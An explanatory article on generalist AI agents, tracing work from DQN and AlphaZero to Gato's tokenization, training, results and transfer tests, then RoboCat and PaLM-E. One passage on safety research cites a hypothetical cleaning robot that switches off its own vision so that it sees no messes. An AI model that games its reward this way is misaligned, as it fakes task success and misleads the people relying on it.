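# Generalist agents built on foundation models, from Gato to SIMA and Genie

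## What did researchers expect a general agent to look like before language models?

A generalist agent is a single neural network, with one set of weights, that acts in many different environments. The same network might play a dozen video games, steer a robot arm and follow typed instructions. In the 2020s researchers began building these agents on foundation models, which are large networks trained to predict huge amounts of existing text, images or video and then adapted to many tasks. Much of the best-known work comes from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Gato (2022) handles hundreds of tasks with one network. The SIMA agents (2024 and 2025) play 3D video games by watching the screen and pressing keys. The Genie models (from 2024) generate playable worlds in which other agents can practise.

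Through the later 2010s, DeepMind and OpenAI put a great deal of work into agents that began with no knowledge and learned by trial and error in games and simulations. Many researchers expected this work to produce the first general AI, meaning a system that can handle roughly the range of problems people can.

### Learning Breakout from the score

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. DeepMind first made this work from raw pixels on seven Atari games, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). One of them was Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In the paper's setup, the game is the environment and the learner is the agent. At each step the agent receives an observation, which is the picture on the screen,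 and picks one of the few actions the joystick allows. It then receives a reward, which is the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, and it has to learn this rule without being told what the paddle is for.

The hard part is that rewards come late. The points for a brick arrive well after the paddle movement that sent the ball there, and in some games the gap runs to thousands of steps. DeepMind's program, the deep Q-network or DQN, copes by learning a number for every possible action: an estimate of all the reward still to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in situation s. Correct values have to satisfy this equation:

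Q(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows the action, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for a little less. The value of an action is the points it earns now plus the discounted value of the best next move. Training repeatedly moves the network's estimate on the left towards the quantity on the right. Over time, the network learns to assign some of the value of hitting a brick to the earlier paddle movement that made the hit possible.

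The network started with random weights, and its first moves were random too. Over the first million frames, Mnih and colleagues lowered the share of random moves from 100% to 10%, which left the program some chance of discovering something new. The program also stored its last million frames of experience and trained on random samples from them. Without random sampling, it would have trained on runs of nearly identical frames, and a policy that currently favoured moving left would have trained on little except the left side of the screen.

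In 2015, an improved version of DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall in Breakout, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) singled out this trick. It also noted that a person playing Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, while DQN had to learn the task "totally from scratch". Researchers still describe an agent as trained from scratch when its network starts from random values and learns only from acting in its environments.

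A network could also learn Breakout by imitation. Somebody records a person playing, pairing each frame with the joystick move, and trains the network to reproduce the moves without using any reward. Learning tends to be faster this way because every frame comes with a right answer, while the score changes only occasionally. But if the recorded players never dig the tunnel, the network probably won't learn to dig it either.

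Pretraining is even further removed from playing the game. A model learns to predict parts of a large body of existing material, such as the next word of a text, without controls, a score or a single task to perform. It may learn that balls bounce, but the training doesn't teach it to prefer one action to another. Developers who want an agent therefore usually follow pretraining with imitation learning, RL or both.

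### Why games looked like the road to general AI

Researchers used Atari games to test generality from the start. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a common interface to hundreds of them to evaluate "general, domain-independent AI technology". DQN impressed people because its makers had to change so little from one game to the next. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that, with the same network design and settings throughout, it beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games and performed at over 75% of a professional player's level in more than half. A few games took much longer, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

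Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied the approach to board games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and learned by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it was superhuman at all three, and it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the previous year's computer chess champion.

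OpenAI then trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a team video game in which each side sees only part of the map. A match lasts about 45 minutes and takes the agent some 20,000 decisions, while a chess game usually lasts 80 moves. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five trained for ten months by playing itself, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

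In six years, the environments had gone from Pong to Dota 2, a game with hidden information and professional leagues. Berner and colleagues attributed their success mainly to scale, having run existing RL techniques on thousands of processors for months. This suggested that a rich enough simulated world and more computing power might produce agents that could do much more.

### One game each

Each trained network still played only one game. DQN used the same training method for every game but trained a new network for each. Silver and colleagues likewise trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each board game. OpenAI Five played only a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the 117 heroes. Hand-written scripts bought items, and the system received the state of the game as arrays of numbers instead of images. The team also wrote the reward by hand, adding points for things like collecting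 resources, and found that these additions mattered for training.

Even changes within a single game caused trouble. Dota 2's publisher kept updating the game, and OpenAI kept revising its own code. Retraining from scratch after each change would have cost too much, so Berner and colleagues developed techniques for adapting the old network to the new version, which they called surgery, and used them more than twenty times.

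Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, measured how narrow such learning could be. They trained an agent on Breakout, using a newer algorithm than DQN, until it scored 302. Then they changed how the game looked but not its rules. Adding a plain rectangle to the background cut the score to 3, and adding a few diagonal lines cut it to 0. Researchers call an environment that is kept out of training and used only to test whether a skill carries over a held-out environment. Training the agent further on the altered game took at least as long as starting again with a random network. In the version with the rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while the previously trained ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time.

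Gamrian and Goldberg then left the policy unchanged and trained a second network to redraw each altered frame in the style of the original game. Given the redrawn frames, the same policy scored between 300 and 362. It had learned to play Breakout well enough, but its skill depended on how the screen looked. *Schema Networks* (2017) had reported a similar weakness a year earlier, in an agent that trained on standard Breakout and struggled with variations such as an extra wall in the middle. DeepMind later worked on the problem with XLand, a simulated environment that generates enormous numbers of different worlds and tasks, and with AdA, an agent that learned by RL inside it.

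### Who made the forecast, and how firmly

The from-scratch forecast is that the first general AI would be an RL agent trained from scratch in environments. It would be wrong if the first general AI were not an agent, or if it were an agent that had not been trained from scratch. It is hard to find anyone who publicly endorsed the whole forecast.

Silver, Singh and colleagues made the fullest theoretical case in *Reward is enough* (2021). All four authors worked at DeepMind. David Silver had helped build DQN and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their hypothesis is that intelligence, with all its abilities, can be understood as serving to maximize an agent's reward in its environment. Their example is a squirrel whose only goal is to keep hunger down. It has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels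 about the location. A simple goal in a complicated world thus requires perception, memory and social intelligence, without anyone having to specify these as separate goals.

"Reward Is Enough" makes a claim about what reward could explain in principle. It leaves the nature of the agent open and allows for inborn knowledge, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn. Strictly read, the hypothesis therefore does not require training from scratch.

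"Reward is enough" also conjectures, more practically, that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in fact develop this kind of intelligence, and so "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence". The paper gives no date and explicitly offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. The lack of a guarantee matters for a forecast, because a method that needs an impractical amount of experience may be sufficient in principle while another method gets there first.

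Silver and colleagues make their strongest case for reinforcement learning (RL) when they criticize the alternatives. They argue that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions, that imitation may stay within what people already do, and that a fixed data set solves only problems that the data already largely solve. For example, recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. In environments as complex as the natural world, they write, RL agents "may be the only feasible solutions". But these arguments concern how far each method can eventually go. Someone could accept all of them and still expect a model trained on human text to become broadly capable sooner, because the text already contains so much of what people know.

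Critics mostly disputed the claim of principle. *Reward is not enough* (2022) calls RL an incomplete framework for intelligence, traces the idea to the economist's picture of a purely self-interested human, and argues that it overlaps with radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues had already answered part of this by noting that an RL agent, unlike the behaviourists' subject, may build and use internal states. The dispute has little bearing on which kind of system would arrive first.

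OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a software platform that let an agent use a thousand games and other programs as a person does, by viewing the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The stated goal was one agent that could use its experience in these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, which "would be a major step towards general intelligence". On the day of the release, Jack Clark, who worked on the project, wrote in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI that AI's new battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets" (Clark, 2016). Clark offered this as a personal impression and contrasted it with the received wisdom that data was the crucial fuel.

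Universe also fits poorly with the expectation that a general agent would learn from scratch. In the same announcement, OpenAI criticized the standard practice of starting agents from nothing on each task and letting them "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". It wanted agents to carry knowledge from task to task, and it had found it extremely useful to train them to imitate recorded human play before any RL. OpenAI expected breadth of experience in environments to matter, rather than starting from scratch.

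Safety researchers adopted the same picture of the future system, though cautiously. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates many of its problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for an office free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. Several of the problems make sense only for a system that acts and collects reward, and the paper lists "the increasing promise of reinforcement learning" among its reasons for concern. But it focuses on RL agents and supervised systems "for concreteness" and says other paradigms are possible, so it would be unfair to judge the robot as a prediction.

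The forecast was therefore more a working assumption than a published prediction, visible in what the laboratories chose to build and in the examples safety researchers used. The strongest published claims are about what reward-driven agents could eventually do, and even those are hedged.

### Breadth without an environment

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model pretrained to predict text. It could translate, answer questions and write passable prose on a vast range of subjects, often after a few examples in its prompt, and it had learned all this without acting in any environment. Silver and colleagues cite GPT-3 and grant that predicting text had brought progress on many language problems at once, but argue that language also has purposes and consequences, and uses that no corpus can cover in advance. They may be right about the limits of learning from text, but GPT-3 was still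 broad in a way that DQN, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five were not.

Researchers had already begun to use pretraining to build agents. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), DeepMind's paper on the second SIMA agent, early agents trained from scratch largely failed outside the settings they had trained in, so researchers added vision networks pretrained to classify objects and, for agents that followed instructions, pretrained representations of words and sentences. After GPT-3, they borrowed the training method too. In 2022 DeepMind trained Gato to predict button presses and robot movements in much the way a language model predicts the next word.

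## How does Gato turn hundreds of tasks into one prediction problem?

A language model works with tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The same method works when some of the tokens stand for button presses or the force in a robot's elbow. To build Gato, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022) converted recordings of hundreds of tasks into sequences of tokens and trained a single transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, to predict how the sequences continue.

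### From torques to tokens

Gato's data comes in four kinds, and each has its own conversion.

| Kind of data | Conversion | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Division into subwords (common words and word fragments) from a list of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Division into patches of 16×16 pixels | None: patches enter the network as pixel values |
| Discrete values, such as button presses | None needed, since they are already whole numbers | 0 to 1,023 |
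| Continuous values, such as joint angles and torques | Squeezing into the range −1 to 1 where necessary, then division into 1,024 equal bins | 32,000 to 33,023 |

Suppose a recording shows a robot motor applying a torque (a turning force) of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Gato divides this scale into 1,024 equal bins, each 2/1,024, or about 0.002, wide. The value 0.5 is 1.5 above the bottom of the scale, and 1.5 divided by 2/1,024 is 768, so the torque falls in bin 768, counting from zero. Adding 32,000, to avoid overlapping with the numbers used for text, gives token 32,768. When the trained network outputs this token, the software reverses these steps and sends the motor a torque of about 0.5.

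Actions never need more than this, because every environment in Gato's training defines them between −1 and 1. Sensor readings can be larger. To bring them into the same range, Reed and colleagues used mu-law encoding, a formula they took from work on generating audio:

F(x) = sgn(x) × log(μ|x| + 1) / log(Mμ + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x, so negative readings stay negative. Suppose a sensor measures a joint speed of 5. The numerator is log(501), about 6.217, and the denominator is log(25,601), about 10.150, so F(5) is about 0.612. This is 1.612 above the bottom of the scale, in bin 825, so the reading becomes token 32,825.

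The logarithm gives small values more precision. With 1,024 equal bins from −256 to 256, each bin would be half a unit wide, and joint angles of 0.1 and 0.4 would receive the same token. With mu-law encoding, the bins nearest zero are about 0.0002 wide. Large values get less precision in return. The values 5 and 6 are nine bins apart, but 100 and 101 are only half a bin apart, and everything above 256 goes in the last bin.

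The paper is unclear about which values are squeezed. Its main text limits the squeezing to values outside the range, while its appendix applies the formula to every continuous observation. Under the appendix's rule, a joint angle of 0.5 becomes token 32,710, while a torque of 0.5 becomes token 32,768.

Gato converts each input into a vector of 2,048 numbers before passing it to the transformer. It looks up the vectors for text, button presses and continuous values in a table learned during training. For each image patch, a small vision network computes the vector from the pixels, and Gato adds a code for the patch's position in the image. Button presses share token numbers with some of the text, so the number 3 may stand for a joystick direction in one sequence and a word fragment in another. The network has to infer which it is from the surrounding tokens.

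Each timestep of a recording contributes its observation, then a separator token, then the action. A game with an 80×64-pixel picture and one button press per step would need 22 tokens per step, with 20 for the image patches, one for the separator and one for the action. The network takes in 1,024 tokens at a time, or about 46 steps of this game.

### The masked loss

During training, the network goes through a sequence and at each position assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss measures how badly it did:

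L(θ, B) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) × log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

B is a batch of sequences, b indexes a sequence in the batch, l is a position in that sequence and θ is the network's weights. The last factor is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that came next. If the recorded player moved left and the network had assigned "left" a probability of 0.8, that token adds 0.22 to the loss. If the probability was 0.1, it adds 2.30. Training changes the weights to reduce the total, which makes the recorded actions more probable. This is imitation learning with the loss that language models use for words.

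The mask m(b, l) equals 1 if the token is text or a recorded action and 0 otherwise, so errors in predicting images or sensor readings don't add to the loss. The network still receives those observations as context for choosing the action. In the 22-token game above, it uses all the patches, but only the button press counts towards the loss.

Reed and colleagues say little about why they didn't train Gato to predict observations, beyond calling such prediction an interesting direction for future work. The design suggests two likely reasons. When Gato plays a game, the game supplies the next picture, so the network only has to produce the next move. Image patches also have no token numbers, so none of the network's possible outputs would be the right answer for a patch.

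The drawback of the masked loss is that it does not directly train Gato to predict how its actions will change the environment. A model that makes such predictions is called a world model.

### Prompts and the action loop

Many of Gato's tasks look alike. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the same arm may have to reach for a spot, push an object or pick it up. The current observation alone may not be enough to determine which of these the network should do.

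Gato's designers indicated each task by putting an example at the start of the sequence, a method borrowed from language models, instead of giving the task a code number. In training, a quarter of the sequences began with part of another episode (one complete attempt at a task) by the same recorded agent on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, which showed what success looked like, and the other half from random points. In tests, the prompt was normally the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

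After the prompt, the software adds the environment's first observation to the sequence as tokens. The network then outputs an action one token at a time. An action for a robot arm with several motors needs several tokens, and the network predicts each one based on those before it. Once the action is complete, the software decodes it and sends it to the environment. The software then adds the environment's next observation to the sequence, and the process repeats.

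The network uses its own past actions as evidence of which task it is performing, so an early move that happens to fit a different task may lead it to continue with that task instead. Earlier research called this effect self-delusion. The prompt also makes it less likely, because the demonstration at the start shows which task is meant.

Examples in a prompt had taught GPT-3 new tasks, but in early tests on unfamiliar environments, Gato did not do significantly better with a demonstration in its prompt than with no prompt. Reed and colleagues attribute this to the short context. One observation with images can take more than a hundred tokens, so Gato's 1,024-token context may cover only a few timesteps. To teach Gato new tasks, they had to train the network further.

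The real robot added a speed constraint, because its arm needed a command 20 times a second. This is why Gato has only about 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Even at that size, the team had to cut the context to a single step and have the network output all parts of a movement at once. Gato still took about 0.01 seconds longer than the 0.05 seconds available for each command.

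### 604 tasks, and who performed them first

Gato's training data covers 596 control tasks, in which an agent has to act, and 8 datasets of text or of images with text. Reed and colleagues count each dataset as one task, for a total of 604. On average, 85.3% of each training batch came from the control tasks and 14.7% from the text and image datasets.

Gato trained for 1 million steps over about four days. Each step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 524 billion tokens. The control recordings alone contain about 1.5 trillion, so the network never trained on most of them, but the sampling was very uneven. The recordings of 51 Atari games hold only 1.26 billion tokens and received 9.5% of the sampling weight, so the network went through them roughly 40 times. The largest dataset holds 791 billion tokens from simulated bodies with randomly altered joints and limbs, and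 the network trained on about 2% of it.

The total of 604 tasks depends a good deal on what counts as a separate task. DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment, supplies 254 of them, and most are levels whose map hardly changes between episodes. Another 110 come from four versions of one collection of physics simulations. A further 38 use walking and hopping figures made by removing limbs from three basic bodies. Gato therefore did not learn 604 unrelated skills, but its range is still much wider than that of any system in the previous section because it includes text and a physical robot.

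Nearly all the control recordings came from other AI agents, most of which had learned by RL. For Atari, Reed and colleagues trained an RL agent on each of 51 games for 200 million steps and recorded around 20,000 episodes per game. Agents play badly early in training, so the team found it best to keep only episodes that reached at least 80% of the best level the agent had sustained. This filter probably removed most of the Atari episodes, since the 51 games should have yielded about a million and the training set lists 63,400.

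There were exceptions. In BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, the recordings came from a scripted bot that had information a player would not have. For four robot-arm tasks, they came from an RL agent that had itself learned from human demonstrations. In DeepMind Lab, a single RL agent trained on 18 levels together, rather than a specialist for each level, provided the recordings for all the other levels.

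Reed and colleagues used trained agents as teachers because the web offers enormous amounts of text but had no comparable collection of observations paired with actions. In a simulator, a trained agent can produce as many good recordings as needed.

### How well it performed

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and scaled its average score so that 0 matches a policy that acts at random and 100 matches the expert that made the recordings. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. The paper counts these out of all 604 tasks, but the vision and language datasets have no expert score, so the 595 simulated tasks are a fairer total. Average scores differ widely between groups of tasks.

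| Environments | Tasks | Teacher | Gato's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 46 | Scripted bot | 93 |
| DeepMind Lab (first-person 3D levels) | 254 | RL agent | 91 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | RL agents | 87 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | RL agent | 68 |
| Control Suite, from sensor readings | 30 | RL agents | 64 |
| Procgen (games with generated levels) | 16 | RL agents | 61 |
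| Atari | 51 | RL agents | 31 |
| Control Suite, from images | 28 | RL agents | 26 |

Given its size and score, DeepMind Lab probably accounts for about half of the 450 successes. In the two Control Suite rows, Gato did far better when the simulator gave it the positions of the body's parts than when it had to work from pictures. In Meta-World, too, it received the simulator's internal state, which no real robot arm would have.

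On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 games and more than doubled it in 11 of them. This is consistent with its low score of 31 in the table, because the teachers were often far better than people. The teachers beat the average human in 44 of the 51 games, and so did a network of the same size and design as Gato that the team trained only on Atari, in the same 44 games. Imitation could therefore produce superhuman scores, and Gato's weaker result came at least partly from having to learn so many other tasks with the same network.

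The test on the real robot used blocks whose shapes were absent from the training data. Gato had to put the red block on the blue one and ignore the green one. It succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, about the same as the 49% for an earlier system that had also learned by imitation but was trained only on this task. The task made up less than 3% of Gato's training.

Gato's language was much weaker. Reed and colleagues call its dialogue rudimentary and its replies relevant but often superficial or wrong. *DeepMind's Gato*, in AI Business, cites an example from the paper in which Gato named Marseille as the capital of France on one occasion and Paris on another. Pure text made up only 6.7% of the training, or about 35 billion tokens, and the network was small for a language model even in 2022.

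Nando de Freitas, one of the project's senior authors, took Gato as evidence that general AI was now "all about scale", according to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a summary in the newsletter The Batch. The same summary reports that Gary Marcus of New York University replied by pointing out that large networks still produced baffling sentences and behaviour alongside their successes. The Marseille answer illustrates Marcus's point, but it is little evidence of what a larger network would do, because Gato had to be small enough to control a robot in real time.

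### No language model underneath

Gato learned from text, captions and control recordings together in a single training run, without starting from a pretrained model. Many of its successors are instead language models that were later trained to act.

Gato is an awkward case for the from-scratch forecast because it began as an untrained network, like DQN, but did not learn by acting in its environments. Reed and colleagues call the result a pretrained model because they went on to fine-tune it for new tasks. In that sense, Gato was its own foundation model, trained mostly to predict behaviour.

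A pretrained start might have helped Gato a great deal. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) built an agent called GEA from a model already trained on huge numbers of images and texts. To measure the effect of that pretraining, they trained a small version of GEA again from random starting weights. Its success rate fell from 57% to 9% at picking up objects in simulated houses, from about 85% to 44% in BabyAI, and from 48% to zero on CALVIN, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm.

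Most of the benefit seems to have come from pretraining the part of the model that processes images. With only that part pretrained, the network scored 34.5% at picking up objects and matched the fully pretrained version in Procgen. With only the language part pretrained, it scored 9.5% at picking up objects, hardly better than when it started from random weights.

These experiments used a short training run and about a third of GEA's recordings. Starting from random weights should hurt less with more data, and Gato had far more. In BabyAI, Gato scored 93% and the full GEA 91%, but GEA learned from images and from a hundredth as many demonstrations. On Atari, Gato reached 31% of expert performance and GEA 33%. Pretraining appears to have greatly reduced the data needed in some environments and made little difference in others, but GEA and Gato differ in too many other ways for this comparison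 to be conclusive.

*Game-TARS* (2025), a paper on a later game-playing agent, calls Gato a seminal work for handling so many tasks with one set of weights. It also describes building agents on pretrained language and vision models as mainstream.

### No reinforcement learning of its own

Reed and colleagues trained Gato "in a purely supervised manner", though they saw no reason in principle why RL could not be added. Gato learned to imitate agents that had been trained with reward. Reward affected Gato's training only indirectly, because the researchers used it to select episodes good enough to imitate.

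Most of Gato's skill in control tasks thus came from older research on RL agents, whose behaviour Gato compressed into one network. On average, it performed worse than its teachers in every group of environments the paper lists. For Atari, Reed and colleagues write that the single-game RL agents "still outperform Gato".

Copying successful episodes has a known weakness. Szot and colleagues explain that an imitator's small mistakes lead it into situations its teachers never encountered. The recordings contain little about how to recover, so the imitator makes more mistakes and drifts further from what its teachers did. An agent that practises in the environment encounters these situations itself and can learn to recover from them.

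GEA's developers first trained it by imitation and then added RL in three groups of environments, which allows a direct test of RL's effect. RL raised GEA's success rate from 60.5% to 82.5% at picking up objects and from 15.5% to 50% on a set of household planning tasks. The gain in Procgen was smaller, from 36% to 44% of expert performance. Nobody ran the same test on Gato, but it was trained only by imitation and probably had similar room to improve.

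Gato's method of training one network to imitate specialist agents was still in use in 2025. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that learns to operate computer programs by practising on them. Its developers first trained one agent by RL on all the programs together, but it did worse than agents that had each practised on a single program. So they trained the specialists first, trained one network to imitate their successful runs, and then gave that network further RL practice on several programs. The final agent did better than both the agent trained on everything from the start and the specialists' combined results.

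Specialist models still outperformed Gato, so it isn't obvious what DeepMind gained by merging them. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* sees little value in the merger itself, since 600 smaller networks could have done the same work. It puts more weight on signs that Gato's training on old tasks made some new ones easier to learn.

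## Did learning many tasks at once help with new ones?

Training on one task sometimes makes another easier to learn, an effect researchers call transfer. Transfer would be a good reason to train one network on hundreds of tasks, even though it performs most of them worse than a specialist does. Reed and colleagues tested Gato for transfer by keeping four tasks out of its training data. They then fine-tuned the network on each task separately, training it further on a limited number of demonstrations.

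### Four tasks kept out of training

To find out which part of Gato's earlier training helped with new tasks, Reed and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of the network on the same demonstrations. One had trained on all of Gato's data except that from the four new tasks, and another only on data from the same domain as the new task, such as other Atari games. A third had trained on text and images without control data, and the last started from random weights. Each had 364 million parameters, about a third of Gato's size, to save computing power.

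| Held-out task | Pretrained on all data | Pretrained on the same domain only | Pretrained on text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole hinged to a cart (Control Suite) | Best | Second best | No better than random weights |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm (Meta-World) | Best, by a smaller margin | Close second | Worse than random weights |
| Collecting apples in a 3D level (DeepMind Lab) | No better than same-domain data | Close to the maximum reward of 19 | Better than random weights |
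| Boxing (Atari) | Apparently worse than random weights | Apparently worse than random weights | Apparently worse than random weights |

Data from the same domain helped in three of the four tasks. Adding data from other domains helped further in only two of them, and in the assembly task the extra benefit was small. The case for training on everything at once depends on the benefit from other domains, because a developer who only wanted a good Meta-World agent could have pretrained it on Meta-World.

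The results for text and images make some sense. The cart and the assembly task provide simulator readings and no pictures, so having learned to caption photographs is of little use there. The apple level does provide fairly natural-looking pictures.

Boxing is harder to explain. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data for anything to carry over. That could explain why training on photographs and robot arms didn't help, but pretraining only on dozens of other Atari games didn't help either. Reed and colleagues also cite earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ in controls and strategy as well as appearance. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent learned an altered version of Breakout no faster than a new network did, which suggests that the difficulty was not unique to Gato.

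Each of the four tasks came from a family of environments that the full training data covered. They therefore tested Gato on a new level or a new game rather than a new kind of problem.

### What a larger network added

Reed and colleagues also trained Gato at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. They scored each network's performance as a percentage of an expert's, averaged the scores within each domain and then averaged the domains. Sokoban's single task therefore counts as much as DeepMind Lab's 254 levels. The larger networks did significantly better after training on the same number of tokens.

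These scores come from tasks in the training data, so they mostly show that a larger network can hold more skills at once. Gato does seem to have been limited by its capacity. A network of Gato's full size trained only on Atari beat the average human in nearly twice as many games as Gato did, and one with just 79 million parameters, trained only on Meta-World, succeeded in 96.6% of attempts across the benchmark's 50 tasks.

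Some evidence suggests that size also helped with learning new tasks. When the team fine-tuned all three networks to stack unfamiliar blocks in simulation, the larger ones generally needed fewer demonstrations. The smallest did clearly worse than the others. The middle one got worse when it had only one demonstration because it overfitted, meaning it learned the details of that recording too closely. Reed and colleagues didn't test different sizes on the four held-out tasks, so it is unclear whether pretraining would have helped a larger Gato learn Boxing.

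### Blue on green

Gato's most impressive transfer result came from a real robot arm. Without fine-tuning, Gato stacked a red block on a blue one in about half of its attempts when the blocks had unfamiliar shapes. Its success rate ranged from 24.5% for the hardest of five sets of blocks to 76.5% for the easiest.

In a separate experiment, an earlier version of Gato trained on recordings that included the test shapes and succeeded 75.6% of the time. The comparable system trained only on block stacking improved by about the same amount, from 49% to 74.6%. Some of both gains may have come from better demonstrations, since different agents made these recordings. Still, training on hundreds of other tasks had not noticeably reduced Gato's need to practice with the test shapes.

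After fine-tuning on 10 demonstrations using the test shapes, Gato matched the agent that had produced them. With 100 or 1,000 demonstrations it outperformed that agent, but with 5,000 its performance fell slightly.

Reed and colleagues then tested Gato on putting a blue block on a green one. In all of Gato's robot recordings, the arm had put red on blue. The team used a 3D mouse to steer the real arm through 500 demonstrations of the new task, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations. Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the same data succeeded once in 200. That network usually moved the arm towards the blue block and sometimes got the block on top of the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

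The difference between 60% and 0.5% is strong evidence that pretraining helped, but it doesn't show which part of the pretraining did. Gato's data included about 400,000 successful stacks by the same kind of arm, most of them simulated, so Gato had probably already learned to grip a block and release it without knocking over the one below. A network trained only on those recordings might have done as well. The team would have needed to test that network on the new goal too before crediting the games and the text.

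### "The Game is Over"

De Freitas wrote in a Twitter post in May 2022 that general AI was now a matter of scale, and went on, "The Game is Over!" Marcus, who quotes the post, took it to mean that general AI needed no new paradigm, only more data, more efficiency and bigger servers, and called this position "scaling-über-alles". De Freitas's list of remaining work also included smarter memory, more kinds of input and innovative data.

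Gato's experiments give limited support to de Freitas's claim. Performance rose with size, but there were only three networks, the largest about 15 times the size of the smallest, and the gains were mostly on tasks they had trained on. The Boxing result counts against the simplest version of his claim, since pretraining on more data of the kinds Gato had did not help there at all. Marcus granted that bigger models had kept doing more impressive things but doubted that this would continue all the way to general AI, and an experiment with three sizes of one network could not settle that question.

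A more specific objection is that Gato had breadth without transfer, meaning that it was a collection of separate skills sharing one set of weights. This is mostly right about transfer between distant domains, where a generalist would have the clearest advantage over a set of specialists. Most of the benefit that Reed and colleagues could trace came from closely related data, and Gato needed fine-tuning for every new task because demonstrations in its prompt did not help significantly. But the objection goes too far, because the blue-on-green experiment and the cart task show that earlier training made new tasks easier.

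Reed and colleagues drew a more modest conclusion than de Freitas. They expected that models like Gato could become the default starting point for learning new behaviour, instead of training from scratch. Pretrained models did become the usual starting point, but the ones robot researchers adopted had been trained mainly on web data.

### More games and more robots

Two other projects looked for transfer within a single domain. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained one transformer on recordings of Atari games, and it played up to 46 of them at close to human level. Gato's designers had filtered out poor play, but this model learned from both good and bad play by also predicting how many points would follow. When it played, the software steered it towards actions that went with high scores.

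To test transfer, Lee and colleagues pretrained a model on 41 games and fine-tuned it on the other five, using 1% of the usual data for each. It beat an agent trained from scratch on the same data, so transfer between Atari games is possible, despite Gato's result in Boxing. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the agent trained from scratch also used a different learning method. The model could also learn from bad play, which may have helped by exposing it to far more varied situations than an imitator of experts would see.

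RoboCat (Bousmalis et al., DeepMind, 2023) applied Gato's design to robot arms. It trained on several kinds of arm, both simulated and real, and received its goal as a picture of the finished task. For each new task, people operated the arm to record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. The team fine-tuned a copy of RoboCat on these and let it practise the task about 10,000 times on average. They then added the practice recordings to the training data and trained a new RoboCat on all of it.

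An early version of RoboCat succeeded in 36% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each. A later version, trained on a wider range of tasks, more than doubled that rate. RoboCat also learned to use an arm with a three-fingered gripper, although it had trained only on two-fingered ones. After 1,000 demonstrations, it picked up gears with the new gripper in 86% of attempts. Training on more tasks made new ones easier to learn, but all of the tasks involved robots. Like Gato's tests, these results support the conclusion that experience with robots helps with other robot tasks.

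### A robot that had read the web

In 2023, two Google projects tried to get around the shortage of robot data by starting with models already trained on text and captioned pictures from the web.

Driess and colleagues described the first in *PaLM-E* (2023). They connected PaLM, a large language model, to a pretrained vision network, so that pictures from a robot's camera entered the model as vectors alongside the words. The largest version had 562 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as Gato. PaLM-E's output was text. When asked to fetch a bag of crisps from a drawer, it wrote a step such as opening the drawer, and a separate, smaller policy moved the arm. The model then received a new picture and wrote the next step.

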